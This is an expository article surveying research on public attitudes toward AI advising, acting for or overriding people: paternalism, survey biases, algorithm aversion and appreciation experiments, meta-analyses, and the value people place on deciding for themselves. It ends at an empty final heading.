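# Public attitudes toward letting AI make personal and political decisions for people

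## What it means to let an AI decide for someone, and how attitudes to it are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems recommend investments, rank job applicants and suggest diagnoses, and people differ in how much say they would give such systems over their own lives and over government. Psychologists, political scientists and polling organisations study this willingness, mostly by describing a system to people and asking what they think of it. Their results look contradictory unless one distinguishes between the kinds of authority an AI can have. For example, someone may welcome an AI's opinion on her pension but be angry if the AI locks the money away. Hardly any studies have asked people directly whether they would accept an AI that overrules them for their own good, so most of the evidence on that point comes from answers to related questions.

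### Advice, delegation, replacement and override

Suppose a 40-year-old woman pays 4 per cent of her salary into a pension. An AI with access to her accounts calculates that she will run short of money in old age unless she pays 10 per cent. What happens next depends on how much authority the AI has.

- Advice: the AI recommends 10 per cent, and she decides.
- Delegation: she hands the decision to the AI, which raises the rate without asking her. She can take the decision back whenever she likes.
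- Replacement: the AI takes the place of a human who decided for others. A board of trustees used to set one rate for everybody in her scheme, and now an AI sets it. She had no personal say before and has none now.
- Override: the AI's decision stands against her own. She chooses 4 per cent, the AI sets 10, and 10 per cent leaves her salary.

These do not fall into a simple order. Replacement moves an existing power from one holder to another, and a saver might favour it only because she thinks the trustees are fools. Likewise, people may support replacing a legislator, an official or a judge with an AI because they have a low opinion of whoever holds the post now. Replacement and override can also coincide, since if the trustees can force a rate on her, an AI that takes over their job can too. But asking people who should do the job does not show whether they think anyone should have that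 power.

Engineers have graded machine authority for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps on their own) by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. The scale now current for AI agents, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), has five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. An operator directs every action. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any point. A consultant only supplies expertise and preferences to an agent that leads. An approver hears from the agent when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Even this fifth level, which delegates nearly everything, does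 not let the agent override the user. The paper lists as an open problem that approvers may stop paying attention and approve whatever appears, which would make their right to refuse largely nominal.

The kind of authority seems to change how people respond. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, note that people reject decisions by algorithms more often than decisions by humans, but many prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's. (Much of this literature, especially the older work, uses the term "algorithm" to mean any computational procedure that produces a judgement.) bidt, a German research institute for digital transformation, likewise warns in its overview *Algorithm aversion* that greater autonomy can deepen people's dislike of a system. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) describes algorithmic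 decision-making as a trade in which people give up control over a decision for a better outcome. The saver makes that trade herself under delegation, while someone else makes it for her under override.

Some researchers measure authority more finely by asking respondents to divide influence over an outcome between the AI and humans, for example 30 per cent to the AI and 70 per cent to humans. This decision weight indicates how large a role people will tolerate for the AI, but not whose choice should prevail when the AI and the person disagree.

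### When a decision is paternalistic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry gives three conditions for an act to be paternalistic. The act must interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, it must be done without that person's consent, and the actor must do it only because they believe it will improve the other person's welfare or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good. The entry's first example is compulsory contributions to Social Security, the American public pension.

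Honest advice does not meet the first condition, because the saver remains free to ignore it. Lying counts as interference, and so does withholding information that a person has a right to, so an AI that lied about the consequences of staying at 4 per cent would act paternalistically without touching her money. Revocable delegation does not meet the second condition, because she asked for it. According to the encyclopedia, any sensible view must separate good done to people with their consent from good forced on them. A person who likes both honest advice and revocable delegation has therefore endorsed nothing paternalistic, and should not be counted among those who would let an AI overrule them.

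Overriding someone is paternalistic only when it aims at that person's good. If an AI keeps a car below the speed limit to protect pedestrians, the override is not paternalistic, because it is for the sake of others and not the driver. The pension case is less clear, since a government may force people to save partly so that taxpayers need not support them later, and philosophers have not settled how to classify an act with mixed motives. "Benevolent AI paternalism" here means the clear case, in which the AI overrides someone for that person's own good.

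Paternalism is broader than this. The encyclopedia's second condition covers people who have neither consented nor objected because they do not know what is happening. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a definition that includes interference with a person's decision-making, and acts that are merely indifferent to her values. An AI that set the saver's rate without telling her or finding out what she wanted could fit either definition, even though she had made no choice for it to override.

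Two arrangements are borderline cases of override. The first is the nudge, which alters behaviour by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them or much changing the incentives. Employers nudge staff when they enrol them in a pension automatically and let them leave easily, and an AI does the same if it enrols the saver at 10 per cent and lets her opt out with a click. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call this "libertarian paternalism", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds nothing in their definition that matches its own first condition for paternalism, and suggests that "benevolence" would serve as well. The second is a commitment made in advance. The saver might authorise the AI today to refuse her requests for a lower rate next year. She has consented, but the AI will still be acting against her wishes when it refuses.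 Whether her earlier consent covers the later refusal is disputed, so support for such a scheme is at best partial evidence of support for override.

A careful question about override would also have to specify what kind of mistake the AI is correcting, because people could easily accept an AI that corrects a saver's arithmetic but reject one that corrects her priorities. A weak paternalist interferes only when a person has chosen bad means to her own ends, as when the saver wants a comfortable old age but has miscalculated. A strong paternalist will also correct the ends, for instance when she understands the sums but prefers to spend the money while she is young. Under a separate distinction, a soft paternalist steps in only to establish whether a choice is informed and voluntary, and respects it if it is.

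### Polls: wording, agreement and samples

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys and 12.4 per cent on experiments within surveys. Most did not define terms such as "trust" precisely, and few distinguished emotional reactions from judgements or intentions to act. Almost none studied AI with general, human-like competence, so the review offers little evidence about attitudes to an AI wise enough to overrule people.

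A good opinion poll estimates how many people in a population would give a certain answer to a certain question, but people's answers can depend heavily on the wording. In one experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 51 per cent of respondents favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44 per cent favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". Mentioning a drawback can change answers even more. In January 2003, 68 per cent of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43 per cent did when the question mentioned that there might be thousands of American casualties. A poll would probably also overstate support for letting an AI decide if it described the AI's decisions as superior but didn't mention that nobody could appeal against them.

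Pollsters also sometimes ask two things at once. A European poll asked in a single question about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI, so a respondent who only wants fewer politicians may well say yes.

Surveys are also subject to agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is offered. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), tested for it by reversing statements. For example, some respondents judged the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others the statement that he had not. Without the bias, both versions should yield the same rate of belief. Across 53 questions in the United States and China, the two versions usually yielded different rates, and the original wording sometimes overstated belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

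Averaging support across a statement and its reverse can correct for the pull toward agreement. Suppose 50 per cent agree that an AI should be able to raise a saver's contribution against her wishes, and in the reversed version 70 per cent agree that it should not, which leaves 30 per cent in favour. If the pull toward agreement is equally strong in both versions, true support is 40 per cent and the bias is 10 points. Hill and Roberts suspect that the bias is worse on subjects respondents have never come across, and note that it distorts results most when few people hold the view in question. Both concerns plausibly apply to questions about AI override. Asking respondents to choose between two opposed statements is less prone to this bias than asking whether they agree with one.

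Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a population, typically from a list of home addresses. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, whom survey firms find through advertisements or websites that pay for answers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared answers from 29,937 American adults, surveyed in 2021 through three panels of each kind, with 28 government benchmarks. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from "bogus respondents" who click "Yes" regardless of the question. In the opt-in samples, 15 per cent of young adults said yes to at least ten of sixteen questions, against 1 to 2 per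 cent in the probability panels. So when an opt-in poll finds young people unusually keen on letting an AI decide for them, some of that result may come from careless answers. Probability panels overrepresent politically engaged people, and all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points.

### Experiments inside surveys

In a vignette experiment, respondents are randomly assigned to read different versions of a case. One group might read that a human adviser raised the woman's contribution against her wishes, and the other that an AI did. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a clear difference in their answers comes from the difference in the text. An unrepresentative sample distorts this comparison less than it distorts a percentage, but respondents who answer without reading the text make the difference between groups smaller.

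Researchers often express the difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers around their average). Say people rate the decision from 1, unacceptable, to 7, fully acceptable. The AI version averages 3.9, the human version 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5:

d = (3.9 − 4.5) / 1.5 = −0.4

A negative d means a preference for the human. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.4 puts about 66 per cent of the human-adviser group above the average of the AI group, so the two groups overlap a great deal. But d does not measure the level of support. Averages of 5.4 for the AI and 6.0 for the human, where people accept both deciders, give the same −0.4 as averages of 1.9 and 2.5, where they reject both. A study can therefore find no aversion to AI because respondents would not let anybody,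 human or machine, overrule the saver.

A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents might compare pension plans that differ at random in who sets the rate, whether the saver can refuse it, what the plan costs and how large a pension it promises. From many of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters and how much extra pension would make up for losing the right to refuse. The experiment needs a "none of these" option, because without one it would rank the plans even if respondents would reject all of them in real life.

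### Choices with consequences

All of the methods so far collect answers that have no consequences for the respondent. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real, and economists have measured it mostly with prices. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average. The overstatement was about 10 percentage points larger with conjoint-style methods than with direct questions, contrary to the usual advice in marketing. Other estimates are far higher. In *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons, hypothetical amounts averaged 3.2 times the real ones.

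These figures cannot be used to adjust survey estimates of support for AI downward. They measure what people will pay, and it is uncertain whether surveys overstate or understate people's willingness to let an AI decide. For example, a man who tells a pollster that he would never let a machine choose his investments may accept the ones his bank's app selects by default a week later.

Experimenters can give participants a reason to answer honestly. In one method that Schmidt and Bijmolt describe, a participant names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy at that price. If it is higher, she gets nothing. Her figure determines whether she buys but doesn't affect the price, so she gains nothing by misstating it. In a conjoint task, the experimenter can pick one of the participant's choices at random and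 carry it out. Similar designs let participants choose whether a person or an algorithm makes a forecast for them, with real earnings at stake. The sums are usually small. These methods suit the study of delegation much better than override, because volunteers who are free to leave a laboratory have already consented to most of what happens there.

Votes are binding and secret, so they are good evidence of a real preference, but not necessarily a preference about AI. A vote may reflect views on an AI's role, a candidate or a party, or a wish to protest, and voters who expect an AI candidate to lose risk little by supporting one. Usage records, such as logs of how often customers accept an automated adviser's proposals or switch it off, show what people do over long periods with real money at stake. They cover only people who have the product, and they don't record motives. The main worry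 is that people tend to stay with whatever arrangement they are in, which is why automatic pension enrolment works. A customer who has never switched off an AI may approve of it or may never have opened the settings.

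## When people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's

Most experiments on this subject build on two papers. The first, from 2015, popularised the term "algorithm aversion", which means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. The second, from 2019, introduced "algorithm appreciation", which means giving more weight to the same advice when people believe it came from an algorithm. The results seem opposed but are compatible, because the two teams asked people at different moments and offered them different alternatives. Both papers used tasks with a right answer and algorithms much simpler than current AI.

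### Losing confidence after seeing an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people at a university laboratory play a business school's admissions officer. Participants read facts about real former students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. They then predicted each student's percentile in the class on a measure of success that combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress after two years. Participants also learned that the school had a statistical model, built from data on hundreds of past students, that made the same predictions from the same facts.

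The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw the model make 15 forecasts, along with the true answers. A third group did both, and so could compare the model's errors with their own. The control group did neither. All participants then moved on to forecasts for ten new students, which paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten rounds.

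The model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own, and using the model would have earned them $1.78 rather than $1.38. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not make people as reluctant to rely on their own judgement.

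Confidence ratings, given on a five-point scale, show a similar imbalance. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had only watched it. Confidence in one's own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 after practice, a drop that could be due to chance. People who had watched the model therefore trusted it about as much as themselves. Across the paper's experiments, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would bet on it.

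The effect also appeared with a different task, in an online experiment where 1,036 people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's average error was about half theirs (4.3 ranks against 8.3), but seeing it perform still made people less likely to choose it. In an earlier, smaller run of this experiment, the effect was not statistically clear among those who had seen the model do better. In a further laboratory experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, rather than their own. The aversion appeared there too, although people bet on the model more often than when the alternative was their own forecasts.

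In the airline task, control participants expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17 (the real figures were 6 and 2), and every group thought the model was more likely to be perfect. The hope of a perfect forecast therefore does not explain why people stick with humans. A better explanation may be that they see a human error as a lapse and a model's error as a permanent defect, since participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

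"Aversion" is a strong word for some of these results. Among participants in the airline task who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. That is a real drop, but a majority still bet on the model. The title of a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, states that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly.

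### Weight on advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how much people change their estimates after receiving advice. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the person's actual weight, but the description of its source varied. Some participants read, accurately, that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses.

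The measure is called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses 143 pounds, sees the advice of 163 and settles on 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her guess and the advice, so her weight on advice is 9/20 = 0.45. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it fully scores 1.

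In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, people gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from people (d = 0.42), on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. The same happened when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

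The 2015 and 2019 papers are both consistent with people starting out fairly willing to rely on an algorithm and becoming less willing once they see it err. As Logg and colleagues point out, control participants in 2015 either preferred the model or were indifferent, and support for it was lower among those who had seen it perform. The 2019 participants never learned how their adviser had performed.

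The other difference is whose judgement people compare the algorithm with. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task and let participants choose, before seeing any forecasts, whose estimate would determine their bonus. Eighty-eight per cent chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but participants had more confidence in their own estimates (2.86) than in another participant's (2.53).

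That gap in confidence is modest. The average participant still rated the algorithm well above themselves, yet a third kept their own estimate. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed their intuition even though they recognised that another judgement was more likely to be correct. People can apparently accept that the machine is right and still want to follow their own judgement. This matters for override, where the AI always displaces the person's own judgement.

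Expertise also weakened the preference for algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues gave 301 online participants and 70 American national security professionals the same forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. People who see themselves as the experts on their own lives may also give little weight to advice about how to live, but no experiment in the paper tested this.

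Even participants who preferred the algorithm's advice relied mostly on their own judgement. In another experiment, one group received one person's guess and another received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the person's guess a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's estimate a weight of 1. They gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm than on the person but underweighted it by more.

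### What the pooled experiments find

Later experiments found aversion in some settings and appreciation in others. To make sense of these results, Qin and colleagues (2025) statistically combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, including the 2015 and 2019 experiments, in a meta-analysis titled *AI aversion or appreciation?* They proposed that people favour AI only if they consider it more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personalisation, meaning attention to someone's particular circumstances.

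Consistent with this, people preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans everywhere else (d = −0.50). If answers follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of the AI group would be above the average of the human group in the first case, and about 69 per cent of the human group would be above the average of the AI group in the second. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an article about the research, lists fraud detection and sorting large datasets as tasks for which people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks for which they resist it. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says people resist AI because they want to be seen as unique and suspect that an AI follows a routine and cannot grasp their personal situation.

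The figure of −0.50 combines quite different cases. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates them, after the removal of eight outliers:

| How people see the task | AI more capable | AI not more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Personalisation necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 |

The right-hand column is hardly evidence of aversion in the strict sense, because people there want a human who they think does the job better. They may be wrong about the AI, but better information could change their minds. The −0.43 in the lower left is a bigger problem for anyone who expects people to accept AI once they see it as competent, because here people prefer the human even though the AI seems more capable. That cell rests on only 14 samples, but dividing the tasks differently gave a similar −0.36 from 23 samples.

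The account predicts averages better than single cases. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI excels, the researchers' 80 per cent prediction interval, the range in which four out of five new studies should fall, runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could still find a mild preference for humans. Still, the two conditions seem to capture something specific. When the researchers sorted tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, alone or in combination with the original conditions, none of the combinations significantly predicted appreciation.

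The 2019 dating experiment doesn't fit this account well. Predicting whom Julia will like seems to require attention to Julia, yet participants still leaned towards the algorithm. But they were judging on behalf of a stranger. Many of the studies that Qin and colleagues pooled concern job applicants' reactions to automated interviews and screening, where participants imagine being judged themselves. People may care much more about having their particular circumstances recognised when they are the ones being judged, as they are when an AI overrules them.

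Two other meta-analyses report overall averages. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer research and found an average d of −0.21. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects from 119,358 participants and found an average of −0.15. If scores are normally distributed, an average of −0.15 means that 56 per cent of the human group scored above the AI group's average, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected if there were no preference. Individual effects in that meta-analysis ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, so the average describes few situations.

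### Why the reviews disagree

Much of the disagreement about the average comes from the choice of tasks. Let p be the share of effects that come from tasks where people see AI as more capable and personalisation as unnecessary. With the figures from Qin and colleagues, a simple average across all tasks is then:

0.27p − 0.50(1 − p) = 0.77p − 0.50

If 38 per cent of the effects come from such tasks, the average is −0.21, as in the review by Zehnle and colleagues. At 45 per cent it is −0.15, as in the review by Li and colleagues, and at 65 per cent it is zero. This is only an illustration, since the three teams selected and weighted their studies differently. But the average can move from mild aversion to neutrality without anyone changing their mind, if researchers study more fraud detection and less therapy. Any answer to whether people are averse to AI "in general" therefore depends on the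 mix of tasks studied.

The reviews also differ about robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots and other embodied forms drew the most negative responses. One possible reason is that Qin and colleagues' result concerns appreciation, which arises where people already favour AI, while Zehnle and colleagues' covers consumer responses across all kinds of tasks. Embodied AI may also be more common in studies of transport and public safety, where machines can hurt people and where Zehnle and colleagues found especially negative responses. Li and colleagues' result is closer to Zehnle and colleagues'. They found that human-like looks or language lowered acceptance by 0.38, but only 18 of their effects involved such systems.

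Differences of this sort are hard to settle because the studies in a meta-analysis differ in many ways, and nobody randomly assigned some to use robots and others software. Statistical controls help only for features that the team recorded, and adding them can change the results. For example, Li and colleagues found almost no difference between attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17) in a simple comparison, but acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes once they held the other recorded features constant. Qin and colleagues also found weaker appreciation in behaviour.

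This need not conflict with the finding by Zehnle and colleagues that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, which they take as a sign that resistance to AI is often an artefact of research methods. A study can measure behaviour without being realistic, for example by having participants pick an adviser in an imaginary scenario. Li and colleagues had only 7 effects from real-world settings, against 280 from hypothetical ones, so they could conclude almost nothing about realism. They did find that acceptance was 0.36 higher when participants could earn something extra by performing well. Surveys that give people no such reason to be accurate may therefore overstate reluctance to use AI, at least for tasks with a right answer.

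### Change over time

Both reviews that report a trend found that aversion is weakening. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rises by 0.02 with each later year of publication, holding other recorded features constant. At that rate, a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years, although the trend may not be linear. Zehnle and colleagues found aversion close to zero in the most recent years of their data. The change was clearest in what they call cognitive responses, such as judgements of how competent or effective an AI is, which have improved faster than people's comfort with AI.

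The trend is somewhat surprising given the 2015 experiments, because people have had far more opportunity to watch AI make mistakes, which ought to have made them more averse. Perhaps the systems improved enough for their errors to become rarer or harder to notice. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. Or a single error may matter much more in a twenty-minute laboratory session than over months of mostly satisfactory use. The meta-analyses cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they compare different people answering different questions in different years.

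These studies also provide little evidence about current language models. The "algorithm" was a statistical formula in the 2015 work and an average of other people's guesses in the 2019 work. Qin and colleagues published in 2025, but the articles listed in their supplement date from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. Li and colleagues do distinguish general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT, from specialised ones. They found acceptance to be 0.28 higher for general-purpose systems with other features held constant, but a simple comparison showed no clear difference, and only 37 of the 287 effects involved general-purpose systems. It would be unsafe to assume that the aversion or appreciation found in older studies extends to systems that converse fluently and give reasons for their advice.

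People may have preferences even if the average preference is near zero. *In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary findings that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm across diverse settings. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number of people shifted towards it, though a significant number did not shift at all. According to MIT, Lu thinks people judge case by case rather than dividing into enthusiasts and opponents. His meta-analysis supports the case-by-case part, since preferences clearly vary with the task. But it compares tasks, not individuals, so it cannot rule out that some people want a human whatever the task.

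### From judgement to authority

Nearly all of this research concerns who judges better, or whose judgement people would rather rely on, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people would give an algorithm authority to decide for them. A participant who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 chooses to move her estimate a little less than halfway towards it, and could have ignored it. The chart positions and body weights in these experiments also have true values, while there may be no true value for a person's priorities to match. Results from forecasting are therefore more relevant to an AI that corrects a miscalculation than to one that corrects someone's aims.

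The paid choices come closer to a transfer of authority because they were binding. In the business school task, participants who picked the model could not reverse that choice after round three. But they chose to make the transfer, and at most ten dollars was at stake.

Li and colleagues provide the best pooled estimate of how acceptance changes when an AI moves from advising to acting. They classed an AI as "advisory" if it gave non-binding advice and "performative" if it carried out actions with little or no human intervention. With other recorded features held constant, acceptance was 0.34 lower for performative AI. This figure measures reluctance relative to a human, not the level of support, so total resistance to an AI that overrules people could be much greater.

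In the same analysis, acceptance was 0.48 higher when people perceived the AI as more capable than humans. If the two effects add up, this would more than offset the drop in acceptance when an AI acts instead of advising, and people would accept a superior AI that acts more readily than an ordinary one that advises. However, the capability estimate comes from only 21 effects. A more important limitation is that "performative" covers both systems that act at the user's request and systems that decide about people who never asked for them. Li and colleagues did not separate the two, so their estimate for performative AI does not isolate the effect of override.

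In the 2019 experiment, two thirds of the participants chose the algorithm's estimate over their own, and one third kept their own. Overriding that third would have meant paying them according to the algorithm's estimate anyway, on the grounds that they would probably earn more. The experimenters did not ask either group about this. A test of override would need to ask the third whether they would accept it, and the majority whether it would be right to impose their choice on the rest.

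## How the power to correct or refuse a decision changes acceptance

In the forecasting experiments described so far, anyone who chose the algorithm had to accept its forecasts. People become much more willing to rely on an algorithm when they can correct it, even slightly. Other experiments find that people give up money to make a decision themselves. Both results suggest that people would be less willing to accept an AI that overrules them, because they could neither make the decision nor correct it.

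### Adjustable algorithms

In the follow-up to their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people at a university laboratory to predict the percentile scores of 20 real high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts.

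One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own, and 32 per cent chose the model. In another group, people who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76 per cent chose it. When people could instead overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 per cent chose the model. The groups with some control also made smaller errors and earned more. Participants' corrections often made the model's forecasts worse, but this hurt their results less than ignoring the model would have.

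In an online experiment with 816 people, participants were about as willing to use a model's forecasts when they could adjust them by only 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 5 or 10. In a further experiment, the right to adjust forecasts increased people's willingness to use them by about as much when the forecasts came from another participant as when they came from the model.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). They asked 280 online participants to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Rentals averaged 190 bicycles an hour, and the model was typically off by 80. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 per cent relied on it, compared with 51.1 per cent when they could not.

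The table also expresses the permitted adjustment as a share of the average error that participants were told to expect.

| Whose forecasts | Permitted adjustment | Share of average error | Chose them when fixed | Chose them when adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, test scores (laboratory) | 10 points | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Model, test scores (online) | 10 points | 57% | 47% | 71% |
| Model, test scores (online) | 5 points | 29% | 47% | 71% |
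| Model, test scores (online) | 2 points | 11% | 47% | 68% |
| Model, test scores (comparison with a person) | 5 points | 29% | 46% | 69% |
| Another participant, test scores | 5 points | 29% | 21% | 41% |
| Model, bicycle rentals | 50 bicycles | 63% | 51% | 74% |

The bicycle experiment therefore confirms that a generous allowance raises acceptance, but it did not test a very small one.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept a model they could not change if they understood how it worked. They showed some participants graphs of how temperature, wind and the other factors affected the model's forecasts. Of these participants, 63.9 per cent relied on the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who saw no graphs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With groups of this size, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 11 percentage points to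 a rise of about 18. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they knew that they would have to choose, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had studied them. Control probably increases acceptance more than this sort of explanation does, though a better explanation might be more effective than these graphs were.

### Other ways to reduce aversion

Researchers have also tried other remedies for algorithm aversion. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on such interventions and found an average improvement of 0.23, on a scale that can be read like Cohen's d. They compared interventions concerning the human, the algorithm and the context in which people encounter the algorithm. Changes to the context worked best, with an average improvement of 0.55. They consider it promising to tell people how many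 others found the algorithm useful and to describe the task in more objective terms.

The 0.55 is an average for a group of interventions, so it does not measure the effect of control. A standard conversion from percentages gives about 0.55 for the rise in the bicycle experiment as well, and about 1.05 for the rise from 32 to 76 per cent in the laboratory. On this rough comparison, the right to adjust is among the more effective remedies.

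Some remedies increase acceptance without giving people more control. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm does learn made people more willing to trust it. But people can stop following advice, and it is uncertain whether this reassurance would work as well for an AI that can overrule them.

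### The price people put on deciding for themselves

People may want to keep a decision because they expect to choose better than anyone else would. Economists call this the instrumental value of a decision right. The right has intrinsic value if people want it for its own sake. Researchers can separate the two by offering to let people hand a decision to someone who would earn them more money. A person who understands the offer and still declines is giving up money to keep the decision.

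*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found experimentally that people value the right to decide for its own sake. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) shows the size of that value more clearly, using a simpler experiment in which an algorithm offered to take over the decision.

Participants picked one of two coloured shapes. The right shape was worth £10 and the wrong one nothing. The winning shape was random, so people picked correctly half the time, and 60 practice rounds gave them a chance to notice how well they were doing. In each later round, they could choose for themselves or let an algorithm choose. Before deciding, they saw the algorithm's success rate and fee, which varied from round to round. At the end, the researchers drew ten rounds at random and paid out the average result.

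From each participant's decisions, the researchers estimated how much an algorithm had to be worth, on average and after its fee, before that person was as likely to delegate as to choose alone. For someone who cares only about money, this point should be £5, the average value of her own choice:

value of choosing for oneself = 50% × £10 = £5.00

average point of indifference = £8.15

control premium = £8.15 − £5.00 = £3.15

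So the average participant would have slightly preferred tossing a coin herself to using a free algorithm that was right 80 per cent of the time and therefore worth £8 a round.

Overconfidence accounts for part of the premium. On average, participants thought they picked correctly 57 per cent of the time, which would make their own choice worth about £5.70. After correcting for each person's belief about their own accuracy, the premium was £2.50. When participants stood to lose £10 rather than win it, the premium was £4.18, or £3.53 after the same correction, but individuals varied so widely that the difference from the winning rounds could be due to chance.

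The £3.15 premium is a threshold, not an amount people lost every round. Across all rounds with winnings, participants earned an average of £0.71 less per round than they would have by always taking the better option. They kept the choice 47 per cent of the time when the algorithm was the better bet, but delegated only 5 per cent of the time when they were better off choosing for themselves. Carelessness alone would have produced more errors of the second kind.

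Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knew they were paying for control, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. This is fairly weak evidence, since a group can be right on average while many of its members are wrong, and individual estimates were only loosely related to actual performance. Boredom may also explain some of the premium. Participants who delegated had to watch a message saying that the adviser was choosing, so some may have picked shapes themselves just to have something to do. Only 50 people, with an average age of about 25, completed the experiment.

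Other experiments have found similar results. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a study by Owens and colleagues in which people could bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given what participants believed about their own and their partner's chances, they should have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. They gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings as a result.

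### What override takes away

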